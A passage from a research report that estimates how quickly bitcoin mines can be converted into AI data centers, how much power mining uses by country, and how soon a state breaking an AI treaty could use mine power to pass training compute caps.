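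| Rockdale, for AMD, Texas (Riot) | Hall retrofit | 25 | Before mid-January 2026 | January 2026, reported (5 MW) | By June 2026, reported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rockdale, second tenant (Riot) | Rebuild on site | 191 | August 2026, lease | December 2027, promised | June 2028, promised | 16 | 22 |
| Moses Lake, Washington (Keel) | Rebuild on site | 18 gross | June 2026, permit record | 2027, promised | December 2027, promised | Unclear | 18 |
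| Denton, Texas (Core Scientific) | Mostly rebuild on site | 262 | November 2024, state record | December 2025, reported | July 2026, estimated | 14 | 20 |
| Horizon 1 to 4, Childress, Texas (IREN) | Rebuild on site | 200 | June 2025, reported | August 2026, reported | Early 2027, promised | 14 | 20 |

The median time to the first large hall is 12 or 13 months, depending on when in the spring of 2026 Galaxy handed over its first one. The median time to full power is 19 months across the six projects with a dated start of work, and 18 months for the three that are finished. Size made little difference to how long the first hall took. TeraWulf needed a year each for a 16 MW building and a 42 MW one.

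These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because only completed projects have completion dates. Riot planned a 112 MW data center at its Corsicana campus in Texas, with construction to begin in early 2026, according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin Madencisi Riot Platforms 2025'te Rekor Gelir Elde Etti*, a Turkish news report. In November Riot leased the whole campus on quite different terms, and the first plan seems to have lapsed. Keel gave up an option on another 10 MW near Moses Lake, and the table includes neither plan.

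The table also leaves out Cipher's projects and the conversions that HIVE plans at Boden in Sweden, Bitdeer at Tydal in Norway and Hyperscale Data in Michigan. All the sites in the table are in the United States, so it is weaker evidence for countries with different grids and permits.

### Helios and Lake Mariner

Helios, in West Texas, began as a 180 MW bitcoin mine. Galaxy Digital, a crypto trading and investment firm, bought it in 2022 for $65 million, according to COINTURK's *Galaxy, Teksas'taki Helios tesisinde CoreWeave'e 15 yıllık kiralama kapsamında ilk yapay zeka*. That was about $360,000 per megawatt, less than half the price per megawatt that Hut 8 has now agreed to pay for Poolin's sites.

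A speaker in Asianet Newsable's *Why Google, Microsoft, And Meta Are Building In West Texas* recalls that the mining machines at Helios were liquid-cooled, which is unusual. This does not seem to have made the conversion cheap. Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Closes $1.4 Billion Project Financing Facility* (2025) reports that the loan covered 80% of the cost of Phase I, which implies a total of about $1.75 billion, or $13 million per megawatt of IT power. That is as much as a new site with full redundancy costs.

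Galaxy described Phase I as a retrofit and expansion. According to Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios*, Galaxy began converting the first building and clearing land for more at the end of May 2025. Frames for the chillers were visible by late August. Galaxy announced in July 2026 that it had delivered all 133 MW to CoreWeave and that rent had begun in the second quarter (Galaxy Digital, *Galaxy Completes Phase I of Its Helios Data Center Campus*, 2026).

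Most of the capacity probably arrived late in the second quarter. Galaxy's data centers earned $20 million in adjusted gross profit that quarter and $79 million in the third, the first full quarter of the lease, according to The Block's *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit* (2026). If profit was proportional to delivered power, the second-quarter profit equals what the full 133 MW would earn in about 23 days.

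Epoch AI allows two months for chip installation and finishing work after a hall is delivered, so it counts Helios as fully operational from August 30, 2026, 15 months after the start. Epoch estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, or about 65,000 to 70,000 of the Nvidia chips it expects there. To finish in two months, CoreWeave would have had to install over 1,000 chips a day. At the 560 a day it may have managed at Denton, the work would take about four months, so August could be too early unless installation began before the handover.

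TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus is at a former coal plant in Barker, New York. The company kept mining there while it built new AI halls, called CB-1 to CB-5. At the end of September 2025, it had energized 245 MW for mining and 22.5 MW for AI, according to TeraWulf (2025). The AI figure includes CB-1, which has 16 MW of IT power. Crews had begun clearing land for CB-1 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner*.

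The date for CB-2 is less certain. Epoch AI puts it in service at the end of March 2026, partly because TeraWulf expected to finish it that month, but a drone video from May 8 showed that its cooling fans weren't moving. By the end of September, TeraWulf was earning rent on 102 MW (TeraWulf, 2026). That equals the 60 MW Core42 leases in the first two halls plus the 42 MW in CB-3, so TeraWulf must have handed over CB-2 by then. Full power for Core42 therefore took 18 to 24 months. If it took 24, the median for all six projects rises from 19 months to 20.

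CB-3 went up slightly faster than CB-1, although it is more than twice the size. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* dates the clearing of CB-3's land to June 11, 2025, and the drone video showed several of the building's cooling units running eleven months later. Crews also need cooling during tests, so the running units do not prove that the chips were training anything.

TeraWulf's leases at Lake Mariner cover about 520 MW of gross power, more than twice the capacity it had energized for mining. Much of the additional power presumably depends on the grid connection that the coal plant left behind. A state looking for ready power should therefore consider closed power stations as well as mines.

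Lake Mariner also loses less power between the grid and the computers, likely because of its cool climate. Its leases imply about 1.2 MW of gross power per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1.5 MW at Helios. Applying the Helios ratio to every mine would therefore understate how much IT power the northern ones can support.

### Riot's three ways of building

The clearest hall retrofit outside IREN's is at Riot's Rockdale campus in Texas, which has a 700 MW grid connection. AMD leased 25 MW of IT power there in January 2026, and Riot said it had already begun refitting an existing building. The work was to cost $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt, according to Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces Fee Simple Acquisition of Land and First Data Center Lease* (2026). That is little more than a quarter of the cost per megawatt at Helios.

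The first phase was operating and earning rent that same month, and Riot delivered the remaining 20 MW in the second quarter (Riot Platforms, 2026). The date when crews started work is missing, but Riot had begun its formal review of the sites less than a year before the lease. If the work followed the review, the first 5 MW took under 12 months and the full 25 MW under 18. The actual times could be much shorter, because the review and the search for a tenant probably took some of that time.

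Riot is constructing a 191 MW building to Tier 3 standard for its second tenant at Rockdale, a large AI developer. Although the site already has the power and the approvals, Riot expects to need 16 months from the lease to deliver the first 96 MW, and 22 months for the rest. This is the clearest evidence that an existing connection does not remove the construction time.

The same developer has leased Corsicana under a different arrangement, described in Riot Platforms (2026). Riot will supply only land and "powered pads" (prepared ground with an electrical connection), and the tenant will place prefabricated computing modules on them. Riot promises pads for 400 MW of IT power by September 2027, ten months after announcing the lease, and for all 910 MW by July 2028. The tenant must start paying within 60 days of each delivery, whether or not its modules are running.

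If the modules are ready in time, Corsicana would bring far more power into use in about a year than any other project in the table. Factories can build modules while crews work on the site, which should suit a state that wants to prepare in advance. But Corsicana's plan is still only a promise, and Keel's experience suggests that having modules early is not enough.

Keel, the former Bitfarms, stopped mining at Moses Lake on April 28, 2026, and has since demolished the building. The first prefabricated modules had arrived by August, according to Keel Infrastructure (2026). The site also had power and funding by then, but Keel was still waiting for the final permits to put up the new structure. State records give December 3, 2027 as the project's end date, nearly 18 months after site work began in June, according to Data Center Frontier's *Moses Lake Moves From Bitcoin to AI and HPC*.

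### Promised and actual dates

Companies have mostly kept the promises they made a few months ahead. Riot promised AMD two phases, for January and May 2026, and reported that both were on time. TeraWulf said in February that it would energize CB-3 by mid-May, and the fans there were running on May 8. Galaxy finished Phase I by the end of June, as planned. In January it was still promising the first power only for "early 2026", according to Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes ERCOT Interconnection Studies and Secures Approval for Additional 830 Megawatts* (2026), and rent began in the second quarter.

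Promises made about a year ahead have been less reliable. In January 2026, *Bitfarms Files to Convert Cryptomine into AI Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that Moses Lake would be complete by that December. It will now be up to a year late. The original date allowed about seven months from the last day of mining to a finished data center, which was as unrealistic as IREN's first target for Horizon 1.

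Whether TeraWulf has kept to its schedule depends on the milestone. In February it expected to energize CB-4 by the third quarter of 2026 and CB-5 by the fourth. In November it expected to begin delivering CB-4 to its tenant, Fluidstack, in the fourth quarter and CB-5 in early 2027. Core Scientific needs about 90 days between those two stages, so the dates may be consistent. But TeraWulf (2026) also listed all 380 MW of its Fluidstack leases as starting in 2026, and CB-5 will miss that by at least a few weeks. Epoch AI expects CB-5 to reach full capacity at the end of March 2027.

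Some delays come from the market. In May 2026 Keel aimed to sign three leases by the end of the year, but in November its chief executive, Ben Gagnon, admitted it would fall short. Environmental permits in Pennsylvania had also taken longer than he expected, according to Benzinga's *Keel Infrastructure Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By then Keel had shut down all four of its American mines. Neither slow leasing nor slow permitting would delay a state in breakout.

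### Why Memphis took four months

The four-month build that Finke cites as the fastest so far is almost certainly the first site of Elon Musk's xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it built the site in 122 days in 2024. The site housed 100,000 H100s, which would need about 175 MW at 1.75 kilowatts of facility power per chip. That is nearly as much as Helios Phase I, but Galaxy took more than three times as long to deliver Phase I, and delivered its halls without chips.

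xAI's Memphis site was an empty Electrolux appliance factory, not a mine. Because the building already existed, xAI didn't have to pour foundations or put up walls. The site had only a small grid supply at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Musk said it also rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling equipment in the United States. Tesla batteries smoothed the swings in the site's power demand.

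xAI also skipped steps that slow a commercial landlord. It owned the chips and ran the site, so no tenant had to approve the design or inspect the halls before rent could begin. The local health department issued a permit for the turbines only in July 2025, about ten months after the full cluster came online. Residents and environmental groups objected strongly to the pollution, and a company with less money or political support might have had to stop.

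Most of the converted mines have power that Memphis lacked, but their owners still spend a year or more building new halls meant to last through leases of 10 to 20 years. The work includes installing backup equipment. In July 2026, CB-4 at Lake Mariner was mostly complete, but crews were still installing its row of generators.

A state could therefore convert a mine with a sound building faster than the table suggests if it left out the backup equipment and brought in mobile chillers as xAI did. This is an inference from one factory, and no conversion in the table has come close to four months. It would also be hard to do at several sites at once because, if Musk's figure is right, four projects of that size would have used all the mobile cooling equipment in the country.

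For larger sites, the benchmark is the fastest gigawatt build, which is planned to take 12 months. Denton took 20 months to reach about a quarter of a gigawatt. The comparison favors the gigawatt site, because its planned schedule could still slip. Still, neither benchmark supports the idea that mines are unusually quick to build on.

### What the grid connection saves

Mining companies argue that their sites save years because other developers are waiting for power. Gagnon, who was trying to lease out power, said, "Power is the constraint. Everything else is downstream of it." But power has not been the constraint at his own Moses Lake project, which has had it all along. The claim can still be right for a developer who would otherwise have to queue for a connection.

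A developer can usually build a hall while waiting for a grid connection, so a mine saves only the part of the wait that exceeds the construction time. With a four-year wait, the upper end of Bajarin's estimates for important markets, and the median of 19 months to full power, a mine would save about two and a half years. With an 18-month wait, it would save nothing, which is roughly the situation at Core Scientific's Hunt County site.

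Recent contracts involve longer waits. In Kentucky, TeraWulf announced a contract in November 2026 for a second 500 MW at its new Muskie campus. The utility expects to deliver that power in 2029, at least two years after the announcement, if state regulators approve. In Texas, requests for large new connections have reached roughly 430 gigawatts, many of them speculative, according to Asianet Newsable's report of remarks by a Galaxy executive.

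Converting a mine saves time only on the power the site already has. Helios's original 180 MW was nearly enough for Phase I, which draws about 200 MW. Galaxy needed two studies of the effect on the grid, approval from ERCOT and a contract with the local utility to add 830 MW to the 800 MW already approved. Epoch AI does not expect power from the later expansions before 2029. Phase II will be on the same campus, but Galaxy calls it greenfield work.

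A state in breakout could skip the queue, so the time it saved by converting a mine would depend on how quickly it could get equipment. If it had to wait two to three years for a large transformer, using a mine would still save one to two years on its first hall. If it could seize a transformer, or bring in turbines as xAI did, the saving could shrink to a few months or disappear.

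## How much power mining uses, by country

Bitcoin mines worldwide drew an average of about 21.7 gigawatts (GW) in December 2025. By November 2026, when bitcoin's price was less than half its peak, they were probably drawing 19 to 21 GW. Nobody meters this total, so researchers either calculate it from bitcoin's public records and the efficiency of mining machines, or add up the sites they can find. The two methods give fair estimates for the world and the United States, but the figures for several other countries, including China, are little better than guesses.

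### From computation to gigawatts

Anyone can use bitcoin's difficulty, the setting that keeps blocks about ten minutes apart, to calculate how fast the world's miners are guessing. At a difficulty of *D*, finding a block takes *D* × 2^32 guesses on average, and dividing by 600 seconds gives the *hashrate*, the network's guesses per second. In late October 2026 the difficulty was 148.36 trillion, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report. That gives a hashrate of about 1,060 exahashes per second (EH/s).

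The calculation also requires the electricity an average machine uses per guess. One joule per terahash equals one megawatt per EH/s, so multiplying the hashrate in EH/s by the joules used per terahash gives the network's power in megawatts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms and estimated an average of 28.2 joules per terahash in June 2024. The firms together had 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network, which puts the whole network at about 558 EH/s. Multiplying 558 by 28.2 gives 15.7 GW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is 138 terawatt-hours (TWh), which matches the centre's published estimate.

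The hashrate is close to a measurement, so most of the uncertainty lies in the machines' efficiency. The centre also runs a daily index, which, according to its methodology, models a basket of real machines and assumes that miners run only the profitable ones. At the end of January 2024 the index's best guess was 19.0 GW, with a lower bound of 9.1 GW and an upper bound of 44.0 GW. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) explains that the centre had already revised the model once because it sometimes overestimated consumption. Asking firms what they run gives better evidence, although firms willing to answer may own newer machines than the rest.

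A second Cambridge survey, covering slightly more than half the network, puts annualized consumption in December 2025 at about 190 TWh. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reported this preliminary figure from a conference talk. Dividing 190 TWh by 8,760 hours gives the 21.7 GW. The network ran at about 1,066 EH/s that month, which implies an efficiency of 20.4 joules per terahash, 28% better than 18 months earlier. That is believable because the first survey found a 24% improvement in a single year.

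### How the total moved in 2026

Bitcoin fell from about $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s by mid-2026. The network's 30-day average hashrate fell from 1,066 to 940 EH/s in the same period, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), written for the mining-services company Luxor.

The oldest machines stop first, because they use the most electricity per guess. In mid-November a miner earned about $30 a day for each thousandth of an EH/s. At that rate, a machine with the average efficiency of June 2024 would earn $44 per megawatt-hour, slightly less than the $45 that the median firm in the first Cambridge survey paid for electricity. A more efficient machine, using 20 joules per terahash, would earn about $62 per megawatt-hour.

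Power consumption therefore fell by more than the hashrate. At December's efficiency, 940 EH/s would need 19.2 GW, so actual consumption in June was probably somewhat lower. 21shares' *Myth*, a page from a company that sells bitcoin funds, cites the daily Cambridge index at about 151 TWh a year, or 17.2 GW. The index and the survey use different methods, so the whole gap between 17.2 and 21.7 GW can't be attributed to closures.

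The hashrate then recovered, reaching a weekly average of 1,088 EH/s at its October high. Bitcoin's price fell again in November, from about $78,000 to $58,000, and the weekly average hashrate dipped below 1,000 EH/s before returning to about 1,035 on November 21. At 18 to 20 joules per terahash, a hashrate of 1,035 EH/s takes 19 to 21 GW. *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede*, a Turkish news report, put the hashrate on November 24 at 8% below its level a year before, the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021.

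### Counting sites in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) instead looked for individual mines, using trade publications, company accounts, news stories and mining firms' replies to members of Congress. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) lists 137 sites. The agency found the maximum power of 101 of them, which totals 10,275 MW.

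A site count is more useful than a consumption estimate for judging what a state could seize, because it approximates the size of the grid connections. But EIA relied on facilities' own statements of how much power they might use, so its total may include halls that were unfinished at the time. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out 36 known sites without a figure and any sites the staff never found. The agency planned to resolve these uncertainties with a mandatory monthly survey, but dropped it in early 2024 after Riot and a Texas trade group sued.

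EIA estimated consumption from capacity by assuming that mines run at 80% of their maximum, based on information from a few of them. That gives an average of 8.2 GW, or about 70 TWh a year. Deliberate shutdowns can explain only a small part of the 20% shortfall. The firms in the first Cambridge survey reported cutting their use by 888 GWh in 2023, equivalent to switching off about 100 MW all year, out of a combined 7.3 GW in mid-2024. Broken machines and halls that are not yet full probably account for more of the shortfall.

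EIA also made a top-down estimate by taking 38% of the Cambridge index's world range for 2023, which gave 25 to 91 TWh. The site count falls toward the upper end of that range.

### The American share

The first Cambridge survey found that 75.4% of the surveyed firms' mining was in the United States, but American firms were much more willing to take part, and no data came from China. The figure refers to where the machines run. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) repeats it but wrongly ties it to where respondents have their headquarters, which the survey reported separately.

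If 48% of the network answered the survey and 75.4% of that was American, the United States had at least 36% of all mining, even if every firm that didn't answer mined elsewhere. This assumes that hosting companies and their customers did not both report the same machines. The Cambridge survey also cites a rival estimate of 36%, but that would be correct only if nearly every American miner had taken part, so the true share in 2024 was probably higher.

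Dividing EIA's 8.2 GW by the 15.7 GW that the whole network used in June 2024 gives an upper figure of 52% for the US share. That is probably too high, because some of the capacity on EIA's list may not have been running. A defensible range is 36% to 50%, with Luxor's estimate for June 2026 near the bottom at 36.7%. That range gives roughly 7 to 10 GW when applied to the world total for November 2026.

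### Other countries

Mining machines connect to the servers of a *pool*, a group of miners who share their rewards. Only the pool can see where a machine's connection comes from, and a miner can disguise that. The Cambridge centre used to publish a map based on data from pools, but the last data are from January 2022. The newest country figures come from Luxor, which runs a pool and trades in mining hardware. Luxor therefore knows the industry well, but Philpot gives the company's estimates without explaining how it made them.

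The table converts Luxor's figures to power at 20 joules per terahash, so each EH/s takes 20 MW. The next column shows the power that firms in the first Cambridge survey reported for each country, calculated from the country's share of the 7.3 GW. "Measured" means firms' reports cover most of the country's estimated total. "Inferred" means Luxor's estimate is the main evidence. "Guessed" means Luxor's estimate is the main evidence and either miners have strong reasons to hide or the situation is too chaotic to follow.

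| Country | Hashrate, June 2026 (EH/s) | Estimated average power (GW) | Surveyed firms, June 2024 (GW) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 | 6.9 | 5.5 | Mostly measured |
| Russia | 162 | 3.2 | 0.17 | Inferred |
| China | 115 | 2.3 | None | Guessed |
| Paraguay | 44 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Inferred |
| United Arab Emirates | 28 | 0.6 | 0.16 | Inferred |
| Oman | 26 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Inferred |
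| Canada | 24 | 0.5 | 0.52 | Mostly measured |
| Ethiopia | 23 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Inferred |
| Norway | 16 | 0.3 | 0.20 | Mostly measured |
| Kazakhstan | 15 | 0.3 | 0.19 | Mostly measured |
| Finland | 7 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Inferred |
| Iran | 2 | 0.04 | None | Guessed |
| Bhutan | No estimate | No estimate | 0.10 | Measured, 2024 only |

**China** was the center of the industry until the government banned mining in 2021. By May 2022 it was again the second-largest mining country, with about a fifth of the network, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining electricity update* (2022). Luxor estimated China's hashrate at 145 EH/s in late 2025 and has since lowered the estimate to 115 EH/s. Philpot attributes the drop to enforcement in Xinjiang, where TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported rumors of police raids. Illegal miners may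 well run older machines, and at 30 joules per terahash the same hashrate would take 3.5 GW instead of 2.3 GW.

**Russia** is the largest mining country after the United States, but the Cambridge survey reached hardly any of its miners. The survey acknowledges evidence that Russia has much more mining than the 2.3% recorded. The government has banned mining in some regions and proposed new taxes, which gives miners a reason to hide.

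**Kazakhstan** had 13% of the network at the end of 2021, or about 25 EH/s. Machines then used roughly three times as much electricity per guess as they did in 2025, so this took about 1.5 GW. Today's 15 EH/s takes about 0.3 GW. The government rationed electricity and cracked down on illegal operators, so other customers have probably taken up much of the power that miners lost. A recent decree offers tax exemptions and allows gas-powered mining, which could bring some of it back to mining in 2027.

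**Iran**'s mining hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes hit its energy infrastructure in late February 2026. Even at 9 EH/s, its mines used only a few hundred megawatts. Iran's damaged grid and emergency power cuts make it a poor place for an AI cluster, whatever grid connections the mines still have.

The survey badly undercounted mining in **Ethiopia**. The surveyed firms reported about 9 MW there in June 2024, but a year later Luxor estimated the country's mining at 17 EH/s, which takes several hundred megawatts. Miners came for the electricity from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, and a freeze on new permits has since limited their growth. In **Bhutan**, the surveyed firms' 100 MW may be most of the national total, since the state's investment fund runs most of the mining there, but the figure is more than two years old.

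Mines in the **Gulf states** have also grown with government backing. The United Arab Emirates and Oman together have about 54 EH/s of computing power, which uses slightly over 1 GW of electricity, after declines in both countries this year.

In **Canada**, the surveyed firms had about 520 MW in 2024, and Luxor's figure implies 480 MW now. The figures are close partly by luck, because the survey cannot have covered every Canadian miner and some mines have closed since. IREN, for example, is now moving its 160 MW in British Columbia out of mining.

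Among the **Nordic countries**, Norway uses the most power for mining, about 0.3 GW. Its government turned against new mining sites in 2025, and its miners' power use has held steady. Finland's has grown to about 0.14 GW. The Cambridge survey found about 28 MW in Sweden and about 20 MW in Iceland.

**Paraguay** gets cheap hydropower from the Itaipú dam, and its hashrate rose 26% in the year to June 2026. Its miners use about 0.9 GW, more than those in Norway and Canada combined.

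A government that owns its mining sites would not need to requisition them. The extreme case is Venezuela, which reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026 while its estimated hashrate rose to 6 EH/s, nearly all of it from state-run sites.

### Large sites and small ones

A gigawatt spread over hundreds of small mines is much less useful to a state than the same power at three or four large ones. Each site needs its own cooling and security, and a training run split across many sites would depend on long-distance links far slower than those inside a data hall.

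The 101 American sites in EIA's data average 102 MW, but most are smaller. EIA says individual mines can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines, and the largest are known to have 100,000. A modern machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, based on an example in the Cambridge report, so a typical mine would draw 35 to 70 MW and the largest about 350 MW. According to EIA's sources, two neighboring mines at Rockdale, Texas, could each need up to 500 MW.

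A rough estimate from these numbers is that sites above 100 MW have between half and two-thirds of the power at mining sites in the United States. If 76 of the 101 sites are typical ones averaging 52 MW, they have about 4 GW between them. The other 25 then have 6.3 GW, or 61% of the total, at an average of about 250 MW each. If only 60 sites are typical, the large sites' share rises to 70%. But the 36 sites without a figure are probably small, and if they average 30 MW, the share falls from 61% to 55%.

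The big listed companies are above that range. Hut 8's two largest mines have 74% of its mining capacity, and Childress has 82% of the power at IREN's old mines. The share is probably lower outside the United States. Illegal miners in China, for example, would struggle to hide a 200 MW site from the grid company unless local officials protected them.

Some small mines are shipping containers of machines beside a gas well, powered by a generator that burns gas the well's owner would otherwise flare. Other mines sit next to an underused power plant or a dam. According to 21shares, Cambridge found that 26% of mining runs off the grid. A generator at a gas field can also power AI chips, but such a site may offer only a few megawatts. A state should probably not count most off-grid mining among its options, apart from mines that take their power straight from a large plant.

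### Mines that have become AI sites

Each conversion reduces the number of mines. In mid-2024, the firms in the Cambridge survey devoted only 0.46% of their power, about 34 MW, to high-performance computing, which includes AI. By September 2026, the former mines at Denton, Marble, Helios, Lake Mariner and Rockdale, together with IREN's sites, had about 680 MW of IT power in service or handed over to AI tenants. That is about 1 GW of gross power, including cooling and losses. Some of it was never used for mining, because Denton and Helios needed additional supply.

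About another 0.9 GW is already committed to finishing the AI halls planned at Childress, Pecos and Rockdale by mid-2028. The investment firm CoinShares estimates that AI earns about $1.5 million a year in profit per megawatt, three times as much as mining, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. CoinShares expected IREN and the miner Cipher to remove at least 35 EH/s from the network in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 0.7 GW.

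In the second Cambridge survey, however, only about 10% of firms had given any power to AI. More than 40% of the others said they were definitely exploring it, but Neumueller warned at the conference that exploring a conversion does not commit a firm to it. The firms named cost as the biggest obstacle.

### Mines that are only switched off

A mine that shuts down because the bitcoin price is low no longer counts toward the hashrate, but it still has its substation. Between June and October 2026 the network regained nearly 150 EH/s, which takes about 3 GW at 20 joules per terahash. Nobody builds 3 GW of new mines in four months, especially in a slump, so most of that power must have come from partly or fully idle mines with working connections, or from new machines in existing halls. Comparing a monthly average with a weekly one exaggerates the rise a little.

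Estimating idle power by counting idle machines would overstate it. According to a post by Luxor's research arm, quoted in ForkLog (2026), 252 EH/s of old hardware had gone offline by April. The network had shrunk by only 62 EH/s since its peak, so other machines must have made up for most of the loss. Many of them were probably in the same halls, using the same power.

Power contracts can also keep a mine running at a loss. Core Scientific's mining costs in the second quarter of 2026 were far above its mining revenue. Management said it ran the remaining machines only to offset the cost of power it had to pay for until the sites were converted. According to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality*, the company has already cut its fleet by almost half. It will keep its power connections after the remaining machines are gone.

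An unused grid connection can be lost, though, if the owner sells the transformers or the utility gives the capacity to someone else. China is the biggest unknown. After it banned mining, the network's hashrate hit a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School, and by December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. The ban therefore shut down nearly 140 EH/s, which drew up to 8 GW with the machines of that time, several times what China's remaining miners are thought to use. Much of that power has presumably gone to factories and other data centers in the five years since, but neither Luxor's estimates nor a survey of miners would include any substations that are still idle.

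The hashrate before the slump is the best guide to how much grid capacity US mines have connected. In January 2026 they had about 400 EH/s, according to Philpot, which took 8.2 GW at the efficiency of the time. At EIA's 80% utilization, they needed connections for about 10 GW. If the United States had half the network instead of Luxor's 37.5%, the figure would be nearly 14 GW. The same calculation for the world gives 27 GW. AI halls have taken over only a few hundred megawatts of the US capacity since January, so roughly 10 GW should still have been available in late 2026, including mines that were switched off. Perhaps 5 to 7 GW of that was at sites above 100 MW.

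## What a state in breakout could power, and how soon

One gigawatt (GW) of bitcoin mines could power about half a million H100 chips. A state that built up a site on the schedule of Core Scientific's Denton campus would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP about seven months after starting work and a cap of 10^27 FLOP after about 21 months. No state has tried this. These figures are estimates based on commercial projects, and some of the inputs are assumptions that could easily be wrong by half.

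### From gigawatts to chips

Mines with 1 GW of gross power would run about 513,000 H100s. This assumes that gross power is 1.5 times IT power, a ratio drawn mainly from Core Scientific's plans, which leaves 667 MW for computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, citing Nvidia's data sheet for an eight-chip server.

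Other reasonable inputs give similar answers. A gigawatt would run 641,000 H100s at Lake Mariner's gross-to-IT ratio of 1.2, or 487,000 at Marble's 1.58. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 1.75 kilowatts of facility power per chip gives 571,000.

Newer chips would raise the figure. Epoch AI puts Denton at 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW of IT power, or 966 per megawatt, compared with 769 for actual H100s. At that ratio, a gigawatt of mines would support about 644,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart cite much faster growth in performance per watt, about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, the same mine would support two and a half times as much computing after two years. A treaty could slow this growth. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because they would need less electricity.

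### The United States, China and Paraguay

The table applies the same two steps to the two biggest AI powers and to one smaller mining country. Each cell gives a low, middle and high case.

| Country | Gross mine power (GW) | IT power (GW) | H100s it could run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 / 10 / 14 | 3.3 / 6.7 / 9.3 | 2.6 / 5.1 / 7.2 |
| China | 1.2 / 2.9 / 4.4 | 0.8 / 1.9 / 2.9 | 0.6 / 1.5 / 2.3 |
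| Paraguay | 0.25 / 1.1 / 1.7 | 0.17 / 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.13 / 0.6 / 0.9 |

The low American case counts only sites above 100 MW, and the high one assumes that the country had half the bitcoin network before the slump. For China and Paraguay, the middle case is the average power implied by Luxor's estimates divided by 0.8, assuming that mines everywhere run at 80% of capacity, as EIA assumes American ones do. The high case for both countries assumes older machines that use 30 joules per terahash. Paraguay's low case counts only the firms that answered the Cambridge survey in 2024. China's low case is based on a guess that half of its mining happens at sites too small or scattered to use.

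*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates that Chinese mines once used about 5 GW. If all their grid connections still existed, which is unlikely, they could power 2.6 million H100s.

China would probably run short of chips before it ran short of mines. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attribute 1.12 million to China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought in 100,000 to 1 million H100s, some of which may be missing from that count. In the middle case, Chinese mines could power roughly as many chips as the country is thought to own, and most of those chips are presumably already in working data centers.

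Paraguay has plenty of power but hardly any chips to use it. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,000 each. Filling Paraguay's mines with H100s at that price would cost over $17 billion in the middle case, an enormous sum for a small economy. The sellers would have to break the treaty too.

### A training run on Denton's schedule

The dates Epoch AI gives for Denton's stages can be used to calculate how much training a growing site could do. The calculation assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second and uses 40% of that speed for useful training, which gives 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day. It also assumes that the state owns the chips, has them running on the date given for each stage, and can add new ones to a training run already in progress.

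| Stage begins | H100-equivalents | Days of training | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | 8,000 | 214 | 0.6 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| December 31, 2025 | 65,000 | 61 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| March 2, 2026 | 126,000 | 123 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^26 |
| July 3, 2026 | 253,000 | 31 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10 × 10^26 |

The first 8 MW would pass 10^24 FLOP in under four days and 10^25 in 36 days. The run would reach 10^26 in mid-January 2026, between 14 and 15 months after construction began, and 10^27 in early August, after 21 months. Over 80% of the computing would happen in the last five months, so a state aiming for 10^27 would gain little from the small first stage.

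The result for the low cap is less certain than the one for the high cap, because CoreWeave's messages mention only a few racks at Denton as late as November 2025. If ten racks of 72 chips (about 1,800 H100-equivalents) had started work in the middle of that month, they would need 16 days to pass the low cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the state would break it in month 13 instead of month 7. If the site had done no training before the end of December, and then had only the 16,000 chips mentioned in the messages until March, it would reach the high cap of 10^27 FLOP only about two weeks later than in the table.

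The arithmetic precision used in training matters more. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, which implies that each performs 10^15 useful operations per second, 2.5 times the rate assumed here. Training can run that fast in 8-bit arithmetic at about half the chips' peak speed. The estimate that Marble's chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in 148 days also uses the faster rate. At the slower rate, they would take about a year. On Denton's schedule, training would reach 10^27 FLOP between months 17 and 18 at the faster rate, instead of in month 21.

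A state might be unable to expand a run already under way, or might prefer not to. If it waited for all 262 MW before starting, the run would take 114 days and finish in month 24.

### Changing the pace

Denton is only one project, so the next table varies the schedule but keeps the slower training rate. Both retrofit cases assume air-cooled H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each.

| Schedule | Months to pass 10^24 FLOP | Months to pass 10^27 FLOP |
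|---|---|---|
| Denton | 7 | 21 |
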